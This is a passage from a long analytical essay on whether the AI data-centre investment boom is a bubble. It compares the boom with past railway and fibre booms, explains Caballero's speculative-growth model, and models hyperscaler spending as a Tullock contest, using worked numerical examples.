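Shares in Level 3, a new company that was spending about $110 million a week on its network, fell 95%. Global Crossing and WorldCom failed. Much of the fibre sat unused for over a decade until video streaming and other new uses created demand for it in the early 2010s, according to IEEE ComSoc. Shareholders and lenders took most of the losses. The gains went to households and internet companies, which got cheap bandwidth without paying for the cables. Google and Amazon, now two of the largest AI spenders, owe some of their growth to that bandwidth.

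### How large the booms were

Van Nieuwerburgh compared the AI buildout with earlier American investment booms. These are the averages from his March 2026 draft.

| Boom | Years | Average investment per year, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
| AI (projection) | 2025–2032 | 2.8 |

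By September, Van Nieuwerburgh had raised the AI projection to 3.63%. He had also revised the railroad figure, for 1870 to 1890, to 2.24% and the telecoms figure to 1.10%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

The AI projection rose because the September draft included early spending on data centres due to open after 2032. Both drafts use the same cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt, which is the power drawn by five of his 200-megawatt campuses. In March he assumed that 200 gigawatts would open by 2032, at a cost of $8.2 trillion. In September he lowered that to 183 gigawatts, which would cost about $7.5 trillion, but added roughly $2.8 trillion of early spending on another 118 gigawatts due to open later, bringing the total to $10.3 trillion.

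The other rows show money already spent, while most of the AI row is planned spending. The five largest spenders will have spent about $1.2 trillion over 2025 and 2026. Even if all of that counted towards the $10.3 trillion, the industry would have to invest an average of about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032 to reach the total. Van Nieuwerburgh himself expects that another 227 gigawatts of proposed capacity will never be completed.

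A long average also hides the intensity of a short boom. By Odlyzko's estimates, the peak year of Britain's Railway Mania accounted for about a quarter of its total cost. If that year took 7% of GDP, the whole mania cost about 28% of one year's GDP. Spread over the 21 years of Van Nieuwerburgh's revised railroad period, this comes to only 1.3% a year. *Financed Like Utilities*, a newsletter article by vedanjanam, gives a figure near 6% for American railroads in the 1880s, though it deserves less trust than the averages. Comparing AI's average with an earlier boom's peak, or the reverse, would understate the relative size of whichever boom was averaged.

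The rows also measure slightly different things. In an interview with Brookings in October, Van Nieuwerburgh said he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips, which are about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Without them, AI investment would average about 1.2% of GDP a year, roughly half the railroad figure. Estimates of current AI spending vary for similar reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, counts data-centre construction, networking equipment, and only the portion of computer spending above its earlier trend.

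The size of a boom is a poor guide to whether it will fail, though it does show how much could be lost if it does. The telecoms boom is the smallest in the table, yet it ended in some of the largest bankruptcies in American history.

### How often booms end badly

Discussions of AI investment often cite the railway and fibre booms because those booms collapsed. Booms that paid off get much less attention, which makes the historical record look worse than it is.

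Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as wildly speculative and, relative to the economy, comparable to about $2 trillion of investment in the United States of 2010. It also had a crash, in 1837, but the lines it paid for did so well that investors made money, and within a few years people thought the crash had been a mistake. Pamphlets in the 1830s had accused the railways of faking their profits, much as later critics did in the 1840s. The two manias involved the same country, the same technology and many of the same warnings, and differed mainly in how much profitable traffic was left to win. The success of the 1830s also helped to cause the failure of the 1840s, because investors had learned to ignore sceptics.

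Forecasters can also be too cautious. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T to expect 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million, so a company that had built for McKinsey's forecast would have missed almost the whole market.

A fairer test selects every boom that meets a set rule and then looks at what happened next. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) did this for share prices. It found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the rest of the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these, the shares then crashed, falling by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Crashes were more likely after larger rises. The chance of one was about one in five after a gain of 50% over the market, and about four in five after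 a gain of 150%.

Average returns after these rises were still not unusually low, because prices kept rising in many of the industries that didn't crash. Even in the industries that did, prices first rose by about another 30% on average. An investor who sold as soon as an industry looked overheated would have avoided some severe losses but missed some large gains.

This gives a starting estimate, before considering anything specific to AI, of about even odds of a crash in any group of AI shares that has risen that steeply. The estimate applies to each group separately because their circumstances differ. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) argues that chipmakers with high profits are in a quite different position from application start-ups with thin ones, and concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of it. The estimate also concerns share prices,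 which can collapse even when the underlying investment is not a mistake. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the internet boom, but the warehouses and computers it went on to build earned back their cost many times over.

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch examined why some new technologies set off a bubble, a period in which prices exceed what later cash flows justify, while others don't. They compared 88 technologies over about 150 years, including ones that never attracted speculation. They found that a bubble was more likely when people were very uncertain about how the technology would make money, many inexperienced investors were in the market, the public could buy shares in companies devoted to the technology, and the technology made a good story.

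AI clearly meets the conditions of uncertainty and a story, but the opportunity to invest in it directly is more mixed. Someone who buys Amazon shares gets its retail and delivery businesses along with its data centres, while CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, is much closer to a pure bet on AI. These conditions are easier to recognise in past booms than in one still under way, so they work better as warning signs than as a forecast.

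Even the wider samples cover only major technologies, so they leave out most of those that attracted money and came to nothing. This makes new technology look like a safer investment than it was. Pástor and Veronesi, whose 2009 work on technological revolutions Wang and Chen draw on, also showed that the shares of innovative companies can soar and then crash even when every investor is rational. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few investors. Once the whole economy is adopting it, investors can no longer diversify away the risk, so they demand a higher return and will pay less for the shares.

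### Who keeps the gains

In all three histories, customers benefited more than the people who paid for the infrastructure. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) examines how the benefits of innovation were divided across American business from 1948 to 2001. It estimates that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value their innovations created, and that nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

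That figure rests on two estimates. Innovators at first captured about 7% of the value of an improvement, and their extra profit then shrank by around 20% a year as competitors caught up. At that rate, an innovator who starts out keeping 7 cents of each dollar of benefit keeps less than 3 cents after five years.

This supports the view that AI could be extremely valuable to the economy but disappoint its owners. It is weaker evidence that the owners will lose money. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on capital, so an innovator could keep just 2% of the benefit and still earn its investors more than the normal return. His average also covers every kind of innovation, including many that anyone could copy for free. A company that controls scarce chips or electricity may keep more than 2%, at least until others build their own.

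### What is different about AI

AI already has many paying customers, which puts it in a stronger position than fibre was during its boom, when companies built mostly for traffic they expected later. The contrast with the Railway Mania is weaker, because British railways in 1845 also had full trains and good profits. Their investors wrongly assumed that revenue could grow tenfold in about six years.

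Odlyzko tested the railway boom by comparing the revenue that investors needed with what the country could plausibly spend. AI does better on this test. Wachter and Wachter's model implied that the five companies' equipment would have to bring in about $670 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take a third of revenue, customers would have to pay about $1 trillion a year, a little over 3% of American GDP, and many of those customers are abroad. That is still a very large sum, but the railways needed more than 10% of British GDP, which was almost impossible within the time allowed.

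Customers can also start using AI much faster than they could start using electricity or broadband, since anyone with a phone or computer and an internet connection already has the equipment. This favours an early payoff. But a business can buy AI subscriptions in an afternoon and get only a small saving, as the factory owners in David's account did when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The bigger savings may depend on reorganising how the business works, which took those factories decades.

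Today's main buyers are also much richer than the fibre companies, many of which depended on continual borrowing. A hyperscaler can absorb a bad investment that would have bankrupted Level 3, so a disappointment is less likely to cause a chain of failures. But this wealth also lets a company keep spending for longer before anyone forces it to stop, without making the investment any better. The advantage is shrinking. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital expenditure to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, and *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash to debt.

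Of the differences between AI and past booms, the short life of chips most weakens the hope that everyone else will inherit something useful even if investors lose money. Fibre that had been in the ground for ten years still worked when video streaming arrived. A server bought in 2026 would be obsolete well before 2036, and only the buildings and power connections would still be of much use. The short life of chips does help owners who buy too many. Britain had too many railway lines for decades after the Railway Mania, but AI companies can stop replacing their chips, and most of the excess will be gone within about five years.

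## The case that a boom can create the returns it assumes

Investment in AI changes the economy that its future profits will come from. People who argue about whether AI is a bubble usually leave this out and treat those profits as a fact that investors have judged well or badly. New data centres make it easier for others to start businesses that need computing. The owners of AI may also save much of what they earn, which would fund more building. If these effects are strong enough, a boom could help create the returns its investors expected.

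The economist Ricardo Caballero has worked out this idea in the most detail. *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, May 2026) describes an economy in which the same technology can lead to either heavy or light investment, depending on what investors believe.

### From optimism to cheaper money

The process starts with a change of mood among investors, who come to expect large profits from AI. Share prices jump, which raises Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If investors value a data centre at $130 million and a similar one costs $100 million to build, q is 1.3, and companies build more because a builder gains $30 million by adding another.

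Normally a building boom soon undermines itself, because each extra machine earns less than the one before. A delivery firm with ten drivers gets little from an eleventh van. But AI capital can do work that people used to do, as if the van came with its own driver. As long as there are more tasks to hand over, companies can keep adding capital without reducing what each dollar of it earns. The return on each dollar starts to fall again when AI has taken over all the tasks it can, or runs into a limit such as a shortage of power or data.

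Meanwhile, income shifts from workers to the owners of the equipment. Owners are richer, and in the model richer people save a larger share of what they have. More saving eventually lowers the interest rate, though early in the boom the demand for investment can keep rates high. By the end, share prices have come back down relative to the cost of equipment, but the economy has much more capital, and cheap funding makes it worth keeping.

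### Why there are two outcomes

Capital is worth keeping if its yearly earnings cover wear and tear plus the interest its owners require. The economy settles where earnings equal these costs, which in this model can happen at two levels of capital.

At the lower level, companies have too little capital for AI to be worth using. If they add a little more, earnings on capital fall below its cost, so the extra capital isn't worth replacing. With much more capital, AI keeps earnings steady while growing wealth pushes the interest rate down. Past a threshold, earnings exceed the cost, and companies gain by expanding until they reach the higher level, where there are no more tasks for AI to do.

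The table uses the settings from Caballero's charts in a July revision of the paper. He chose them for illustration and did not fit them to any real economy.

| | Low outcome | Threshold | High outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (low outcome = 100) | 100 | 111 | 133 |
| Output (low outcome = 100) | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Wages (low outcome = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 65% | 62% |
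| Yearly earnings per dollar of capital | 9.1 cents | 8.9 cents | 8.6 cents |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

AI is equally capable in all three columns. Each dollar of capital earns slightly less in the high outcome, but its owners accept this because interest rates are also lower.

The economy can fail to reach the high outcome if investors lose confidence partway, perhaps because a new model disappoints or because of a financial shock unrelated to AI. Share prices then drop, companies stop building, equipment wears out, and the economy returns to the low outcome. The pessimists seem to have been right, even though continued investment would have produced the returns the optimists expected.

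Sufficiently productive AI would remove this danger by making the low outcome impossible. If AI turns out to be much less productive than hoped, the high outcome becomes impossible instead, however much confidence there is.

### How the argument changed

In the May version, investors who understood the economy perfectly could still have paid the high prices, because the later economy would justify those prices. Caballero had dropped this claim by June. In the revised model, an economy at the low outcome stays there if investors price capital correctly. It reaches the high outcome only if they overestimate their returns for a while.

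They correct the mistake gradually as results come in. If companies install enough capital to pass the threshold before the optimism fades, prices fall but the capital remains worth replacing. If not, the economy returns to where it started.

In Caballero's example, investors begin by expecting their capital to earn five percentage points a year more than it does. The transition succeeds if that error takes 20 years to halve and fails if it takes one year. These periods aren't forecasts, but AI investors may well correct their expectations quickly, because the large companies report results every quarter and a server has about four to six years to earn back its cost.

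The July revision also clarifies who bears the cost of the boom. Wages never fall below their starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails. Investors earn less than they expected during the boom, put off their own spending to pay for construction, and hold the shares when prices fall. In the high outcome they own more capital, so they don't necessarily lose overall. Still, a boom can succeed in this sense without giving a good return to the people who financed it.

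### What the result depends on

The argument depends on saving by wealthy owners. Without it, the required interest rate would not fall as capital grew, and there would generally be only one outcome. This part of the model is very simple, with workers who save nothing and own no shares, and owners who all hold the same beliefs. In reality, much of the gain from AI could go to pension savers, or to foreign shareholders who invest it elsewhere. AI also has to become large enough to change saving across the whole economy, and Wachter and Wachter put the big companies' AI business at only about 3% of the American economy before the boom.

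Small increases in cost can also remove the high outcome. The May version considers three causes: government deficits that absorb savings, lenders who charge AI builders more, and equipment that becomes obsolete faster. Under the July settings, the high outcome would disappear if the return that investors require rose by 0.2 percentage points, or if yearly depreciation rose from 5% to about 5.2%. The margin is this small partly because the example limits how much work AI can do. If that limit were doubled, the high outcome would persist despite a rise of almost half a percentage point.

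The 5% depreciation rate is too low for AI hardware. It may be reasonable for all capital together, most of which is ordinary buildings and machinery, but a server that lasts five years loses about 20% of its value a year. If all capital wore out that fast, each dollar of it would have to earn about 33 cents a year just to cover replacement, nearly four times what it earns at the threshold. AI could be productive enough to earn that much, but the example doesn't show that it is.

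Caballero calls his work "a possibility argument". It shows that the reasoning is consistent, which counters the view that an overpriced boom must end with nothing of value. It does not estimate the probability that the present boom will reach the high outcome.

### Bubbles that leave something behind

An older version of the argument holds even if the original investors were wrong. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez described a recurring pattern, which Burnett summarises in *Understanding Technological Revolutions* as five great surges since the Industrial Revolution, each lasting 50 to 60 years. Speculators first pay for far more infrastructure than current demand justifies, and a crash ruins many of them. Other businesses then use what they built, often cheaply, and the technology spreads through the economy. Janeway (2025) calls such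 episodes "productive bubbles" and counts railways, electrification and the internet among them. Goswami (2026) applies the idea to AI in *The AI Investment Cycle*, arguing that investment far ahead of revenue is neither unusual nor necessarily irrational.

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue in their book *Boom* that a bubble has a second benefit: it gets many people to invest in the same future at the same time, which makes each investment less risky. In their account of the 1990s, internet providers and search engines made online shops a better investment, and the shops encouraged businesses funded by advertising. Advertising paid for free content, which gave more people a reason to buy an internet connection.

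Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* gives an example of what the dot-com boom produced. In 1999, while competing with Netscape's browser, Microsoft added a feature to its own that let a web page update without reloading. That feature later let people do serious work in a browser, which weakened Microsoft's hold on software.

Spending alone doesn't start this kind of circle. By Stratechery's count, Meta's virtual-reality division had taken in $10.8 billion since late 2020 against costs of $83.2 billion. The essay suggests that the technology might have done better if many start-ups had been working on it, as in a bubble. Or perhaps few people wanted a headset. It's also unclear how much bubbles contributed to the successes, since a technology that people badly wanted would probably have attracted complementary businesses anyway, though more slowly.

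A useful second phase does not follow automatically either. Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026) summarises Perez's account, in which the crash forces governments to regulate and to steer money back towards practical uses. One commentator quoted on the *In the press* page of Perez's website warns that the crash is the end if a technology never becomes good enough to be viable.

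### What AI would leave

The buildings and power works would outlast the chips after a crash, but they account for only $2.6 billion of Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus. Someone who got the buildings and power works for nothing after a bankruptcy would still need $5.6 billion of new computing equipment to run the campus at full size. The $2.6 billion saving is real, but it falls far short of the nearly free bandwidth that internet companies inherited.

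The long-lived part of the investment may matter more than its cost suggests, because power and space have been harder to get than chips. Stratechery quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that the company had been short of power and space rather than chips, and that such assets last 15 to 20 years. The essay also expresses hope that new chip factories and power stations will bring a lasting gain. Trained models and the knowledge of how to build them would also survive a crash, though models go out of date quickly.

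In Caballero's model, a boom's legacy is an economy in which replacing machines is profitable, rather than the old machines themselves. Companies in the high outcome therefore keep buying new ones. Short-lived chips make that outcome harder to reach, though still possible, because more of each year's spending goes on replacement. The gains also disappear sooner if investment stops.

### Prices can fall without a mistake

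A crash in AI shares would not prove that investors had been foolish. Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, two finance professors at the University of Chicago, have shown that uncertainty about growth can itself make a share more valuable. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) explains why with a standard formula:

share price = yearly dividend / (discount rate − growth rate)

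With a dividend of $1, a discount rate of 10% and growth known to be 5%, a share is worth $20. Suppose instead that growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, but the share is worth either $11.11 or $100, which averages $55.56. If investors then learn that growth will be 5%, the price falls by 64%, even though they expected 5% all along. The example is extreme, because no company can grow at 9% forever, but milder versions work the same way.

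This affects investment as well as share prices, because high prices encourage companies to build. Some AI spending may therefore reflect investors' uncertainty about profits rather than the average profit they expect.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) instead explains the rise and fall of stock prices by changes in risk. Once a new technology looks likely to spread through the whole economy, investors demand a higher return, and prices eventually fall even while the news stays good. Investors don't see the fall coming because they don't know in advance which technologies will succeed. Historians keep finding the same rise and fall because they pick out the successes afterwards.

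This second explanation now looks doubtful. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model using Pástor and Veronesi's own code. With the original settings, prices rose and fell only if the decision whether to adopt the technology had to be made on one fixed date. When adoption could happen at the best moment, risk built up gradually and prices kept rising. The dot-com crash didn't fit the theory either, because internet companies' profitability fell along with their share prices, when under the theory it should have been rising. Up to December 2025, AI companies' profitability and share prices were rising together. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if AI shares do crash, growing adoption is unlikely to be the cause. Their criticism does not affect the simpler point about uncertain growth.

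### What this means for reading the spending

Whether a boom can create its own returns is hard to test while the boom lasts. Interest rates are a poor guide. Caballero cites the fall in bond yields around AI releases as evidence, because rates are lower in the high outcome, but he also expects rates to rise during the transition. Wages and saving offer better tests. If AI spread widely and wages fell, the model's account of production would be wrong. If owners' incomes rose and they didn't save more, the high outcome would lose its main support. Supporters of the productive-bubble view can say after any crash that the useful phase is still to come, so they need to set a deadline. Data centres and grid connections that went unused for ten years would be strong evidence against them.

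If the idea is even partly right, high spending is weaker evidence of higher productivity. Wachter and Wachter concluded from the companies' budgets that the companies' AI business must have become about 2.7 times as productive. In Caballero's model, however, investment can surge because investors have become more optimistic, with no change in the technology.

The spending would still be a reason to expect high returns, but partly because it would help cause them. A long queue outside a bank is a good reason to expect the bank to fail, even if nobody in the queue knows anything about its loans, because the withdrawals can bring it down. Likewise, five companies that each invest because they expect the others to keep investing don't provide five separate pieces of evidence about demand for AI. If one of them cut its budget sharply, the others' plans could immediately become worse investments,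 even if customers were using AI as much as before.

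## The case that firms spend because their rivals do

In Caballero's boom, each company's spending makes the others' investments more valuable. Spending can also make rivals' investments less valuable. If customers will mostly settle on one or two providers of AI, every dollar that Microsoft spends lowers Google's chances, and Google may have to spend heavily just to keep the business it has. The companies could then spend enormous sums without expecting much profit.

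Economists first worked out this logic for research laboratories. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. The first laboratory to make a discovery takes the reward, so each one counts the whole reward as its gain from winning. But part of that gain comes at the expense of a rival that would have made the same discovery a little later.

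### Five firms and a trillion dollars

In a contest, competitors spend money to win a prize, and the losers don't get their money back. In the simplest version, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If the firm spends x, all the firms together spend X and the prize is worth V, its expected profit is

(x/X)V − x

The firm adds money as long as another dollar raises its expected winnings by more than a dollar. It stops when

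V(X − x)/X² = 1

With n identical firms, X equals nx, and each firm spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Suppose five firms compete for a prize of $1 trillion in profits. Each spends $1,000 billion × 4/25 = $160 billion, and together they spend $800 billion. A 20% chance of the prize is worth $200 billion, so each firm expects to make $40 billion. Afterwards one firm is $840 billion better off and the other four have each lost $160 billion. The total happens to be close to what the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026, but the example isn't an estimate, because the size of the prize is invented.

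No firm can do better by changing its budget alone. One that cut its spending to $100 billion would expect a profit of $35 billion instead of $40 billion, and one that raised it to $220 billion would expect $36 billion. If all five halved their budgets, each would still have a 20% chance of winning and would expect a profit of $120 billion. But any of them could then raise its expected profit to about $189 billion by spending $246 billion while the others stayed at $80 billion.

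With more firms, each one spends less, but their total spending gets closer to the value of the prize. Two firms would spend $250 billion each, or $500 billion in total, and ten would spend $90 billion each, or $900 billion in total.

### Hope of gain and fear of loss

A firm with no existing profits at stake loses nothing by staying out of the AI race, but Google would lose advertising profits it already earns if a rival's AI assistant replaced web search.

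Suppose the $1 trillion consists of $500 billion in new profit for the winner and $500 billion in existing profit that each loser forfeits. The difference between winning and losing is still $1 trillion, so each firm still spends $160 billion. Its expected result, in billions of dollars, is now

0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 500 − 160 = −460

Each firm expects the race to leave it $460 billion worse off than it is today, but it enters because staying out would cost it $500 billion.

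The table shows other ways of dividing the same trillion. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| New profit for the winner | Existing profit each loser forfeits | Spending per firm | Expected result per firm | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 160 | +40 | 0 |
| 960 | 40 | 160 | 0 | −40 |
| 750 | 250 | 160 | −210 | −250 |
| 500 | 500 | 160 | −460 | −500 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 160 | −960 | −1,000 |

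Spending is the same in every row, so budgets alone don't show whether the companies hope for a gain or fear a loss. They show how big a difference a company sees between winning and losing, not how much it expects to earn. Wachter and Wachter's company-by-company calculation doesn't solve this problem, because it also treats each entire budget as a pursuit of gain.

In the $500 billion case, the four losers forfeit $2 trillion between them and the winner gains far less. The rest goes to customers, who now pay much less for the same things. Suppose instead that the winner took over the losers' profits and there were no new profit. The winner would gain $2 trillion and each loser would still forfeit $500 billion. The gap between winning and losing would rise to $2.5 trillion, so each firm would spend $400 billion, for a total of $2 trillion spent competing for profits the five firms already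 had.

The investment bank Jefferies has warned that the most likely outcome of the AI boom is massive destruction of American capital (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). The contest could lead to that outcome without any company making a mistake, though this doesn't show that Jefferies is right.

### What the contest assumes

The example assumes that a firm that spends twice as much as a rival has twice the rival's chance of winning. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a more general formula, which raises each firm's spending to the power ε, a measure of how strongly spending affects the result. If ε is one half, a firm has to spend four times as much as a rival to have twice the rival's chance, and each of the five firms spends $80 billion instead of $160 billion. If luck alone decides the winner, ε is zero and nobody spends anything.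 Nobody has measured ε for AI, so budgets of $160 billion per firm could imply stakes of $1 trillion if ε is one, or $2 trillion if it is one half.

It also assumes that firms recover none of what they spend. In practice, a company that loses the race can rent out its servers. If every firm could recover half of its spending, each dollar would cost it only 50 cents, and each firm would spend $320 billion. Its net cost would still be $160 billion, so reusable equipment would raise budgets without reducing losses.

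The model's least realistic assumption is probably that there is a single winner. Corchón notes that a firm's chance of winning can also represent its share of the prize. Five equal firms would then each get a fifth of the market and make $40 billion for certain. This is closer to today's AI industry, in which several developers have large revenues.

A lead also does not last long. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a version of an AI model loses value at 3.2 log points a year, which leaves about 4% of its value after twelve months. A model's value depends on how it compares with the others on sale, so a company that takes the lead soon has to spend again to keep it.

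Finally, the firms in the example judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) examines what happens when firms overestimate them. If each of the five firms believes that its own dollars count double, each thinks it has a 33% chance of winning and spends $222 billion. Together they spend $1.11 trillion, more than the prize is worth, and the average firm loses $22 billion even if it had no existing profits at stake. Extreme overconfidence reduces spending, because a firm that feels almost sure of winning sees little need to spend more. In laboratory experiments, people in contests usually spend considerably more than the theory predicts.

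Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress*, reaches a more extreme conclusion by comparing AI companies with students competing for the best-paid jobs. If earnings rise exponentially with skill, each improvement is worth more than the last, and companies may keep investing until nobody will lend them more money. A slightly better chatbot takes a disproportionate share of the market, and most companies don't recover their money. Kuhle notes that Google planned $185 billion of AI capital expenditure for 2026 after a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025. But he fits his model to household incomes, so applying it to AI companies is still an analogy.

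### Less time to wait for information

Rivalry affects when companies invest as well as how much. A company that is unsure about demand can often gain by waiting. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $160 million if demand is strong and $60 million if it is weak, with equal odds. Building now brings an expected profit of $10 million. If the company will know in a year whether demand is strong, it can wait and build only if it is. Ignoring interest, its expected profit is then $30 million, so it should wait even though building now is also expected to be profitable.

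A rival may take the customers while the company waits. If the chance of that is more than two in three, waiting is worth less than $10 million, and the company should build at once. It then has a 50% chance of losing $40 million, a loss it could have avoided by waiting.

*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) found that this effect can be very large. A firm that ignores its competitors invests only when it expects a large profit, whereas competing firms invest when the net present value is barely above zero. *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information* (Hsu and Lambrecht) studied an established firm that doesn't know exactly how much a challenger would have to invest. Even a small chance that the challenger would invest first could make the established firm invest so early that it gained nothing over letting the challenger win.

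A huge order for chips is therefore weaker evidence of expected profit when the buyer has rivals. A company with no competitors would place the order only if it expected a large profit, but a company in a race might place it because it expects to do no worse than if it held back. Racing could also leave less time for safety testing.

Rivalry can also delay investment. Two companies may both hold back because each knows that moving first would start an expensive race, then invest in a rush once one of them moves. The five hyperscalers' spending was roughly flat in 2023 and rose by half in 2024, which would fit this pattern. But they also needed time to find sites and get chips, which could explain the same timing.

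### Why established companies pay to keep others out

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist has more reason to invest in a new technology than a newcomer does. Suppose a search company earns $100 billion as a monopolist. If a newcomer enters with an AI product, competition lowers prices, so the search company earns $40 billion and the newcomer $30 billion. The newcomer would pay up to $30 billion to enter, but the search company would pay up to $60 billion to keep it out. Dasgupta and Stiglitz had also found that pre-empting a rival in this way can be profitable under certain conditions.

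This fits the AI spenders fairly well, since Google has search to protect and Microsoft has office software. But Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* points out that Gilbert and Newbery's main result assumes research spending is certain to produce the invention. When success is uncertain, an established company also has a reason to hold back that a newcomer doesn't, because an early breakthrough would partly replace profits the company already earns.

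Another objection, from Salant (1982) in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, is that Gilbert and Newbery implicitly assumed that nobody could sell a patent after winning it. If the winner can sell, the firm that is best at research always wins, and the monopolist buys the technology instead of outspending everyone. AI companies already do some of this. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so each would profit from a challenger's success. They have kept building anyway, perhaps because a minority stake would not make up for losing their main business, or because the challengers need somewhere to run their models.

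A race can also end early through pre-emption, when one firm's lead makes its rivals give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two kinds of model. In some, research has a predictable result and even a tiny lead is enough for pre-emption. In others, past research doesn't improve a firm's current chances of making the discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one succeeds. None of the five hyperscalers has given up, which suggests that those behind think they can still catch up.

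### What the companies say and do

Executives often describe their choices in much the same terms as the theory. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, and that Alphabet could find other uses for any extra infrastructure. The same month, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that many companies might be overbuilding, but that each was acting rationally because falling behind would leave it badly placed for the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025, he said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

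In October 2026, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, argued against waiting: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

These statements show that executives worry about falling behind, but not which row of the table their companies are in, because "underinvesting" could mean missing new profits or losing existing ones. Executives also have to defend their budgets to shareholders, and the danger of spending too little is a convenient argument because nobody can easily check it. Zuckerberg's remark about overbuilding is more informative, since it did nothing to reassure investors about the industry's returns.

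Budgets also tend to rise together. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Three days later Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend $60–65 billion that year, up from $39 billion in 2024. By early February, Alphabet and Amazon had also announced large increases, even though the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a strong model that it said had cost little to train.

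The simple contest doesn't predict this apparent race, in which budgets rise together. If the four other firms raised their combined spending from $640 billion to $740 billion, the fifth firm's best response would be to cut its own from $160 billion to $120 billion, because each dollar would now add less to its chance of winning. Only a firm with a better than even chance of winning would respond by spending more. For budgets to rise together, something else has to change, such as the firms' estimates of the prize. Each spending announcement might persuade the others that the prize is larger, and if all five raised their estimates by a quarter, they would all spend a quarter more.

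The companies also see many of the same signs of demand and report their results within days of each other, so their budgets would rise together even if they paid no attention to their rivals. A company that raised its budget after a rival's announcement despite having few orders of its own would be better evidence of a race. Meta comes closest because it had no cloud customers waiting for capacity in January 2025, though it could use more chips to improve its advertising.

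Wang and Chen regard the cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, because a company that stopped investing might lose business customers and its partnerships with AI developers. They suggest asking whether the investment brings in additional cash or only preserves the company's position. Suppose a company earns $5 billion a year from cloud services and would lose all of it without new data centres. Spending $20 billion on them could make sense even though the company's profits would not grow.

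### Apple

Apple has plenty of cash and a valuable business to protect, but it has not joined the spending race. Its capital expenditure was about $13 billion in the financial year to September 2025, a fifth of Microsoft's. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. This is close to Salant's alternative of buying the technology from whoever is best at making it.

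In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to score large American companies' use of AI from 1 to 5, based on their annual filings. Since 2023, Apple has been the only one of the seven largest technology companies, the "Magnificent Seven", not to get the top score.

Apple's restraint is hard to explain if rivalry forces every rich technology company to spend. A contest in which some firms have less at stake than others could explain it. Suppose four firms each have $1 trillion at stake. Without a fifth competitor, they would spend $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion together. A fifth firm with $700 billion at stake would gain only about 93 cents in expected winnings from its first dollar, so it would spend nothing. Apple may have less to lose than Google because people will probably still need a phone to use someone else's AI.

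But this explanation fits any pattern of spending if we infer how much a company has at stake from how much it spends. Testing it requires a separate estimate of how much of each company's profit AI threatens. Apple may also have spent less because its managers decided the investment wouldn't be profitable, or because it was slow. Its rivals' fears will look exaggerated if Apple prospers while renting other companies' models, and justified if it has to pay more and more for those models or loses customers to devices built around them.

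The rest of American business has mostly stayed out as well. Yu and colleagues found that the heavy technology spending came from fewer than six of more than 500 companies, and that how much a company used AI had no significant relationship to how much it spent on capital equipment. If there is a race, it is mainly between companies that want to sell AI or computing power, and other companies can use AI without taking part.

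### Could they be spending too little?

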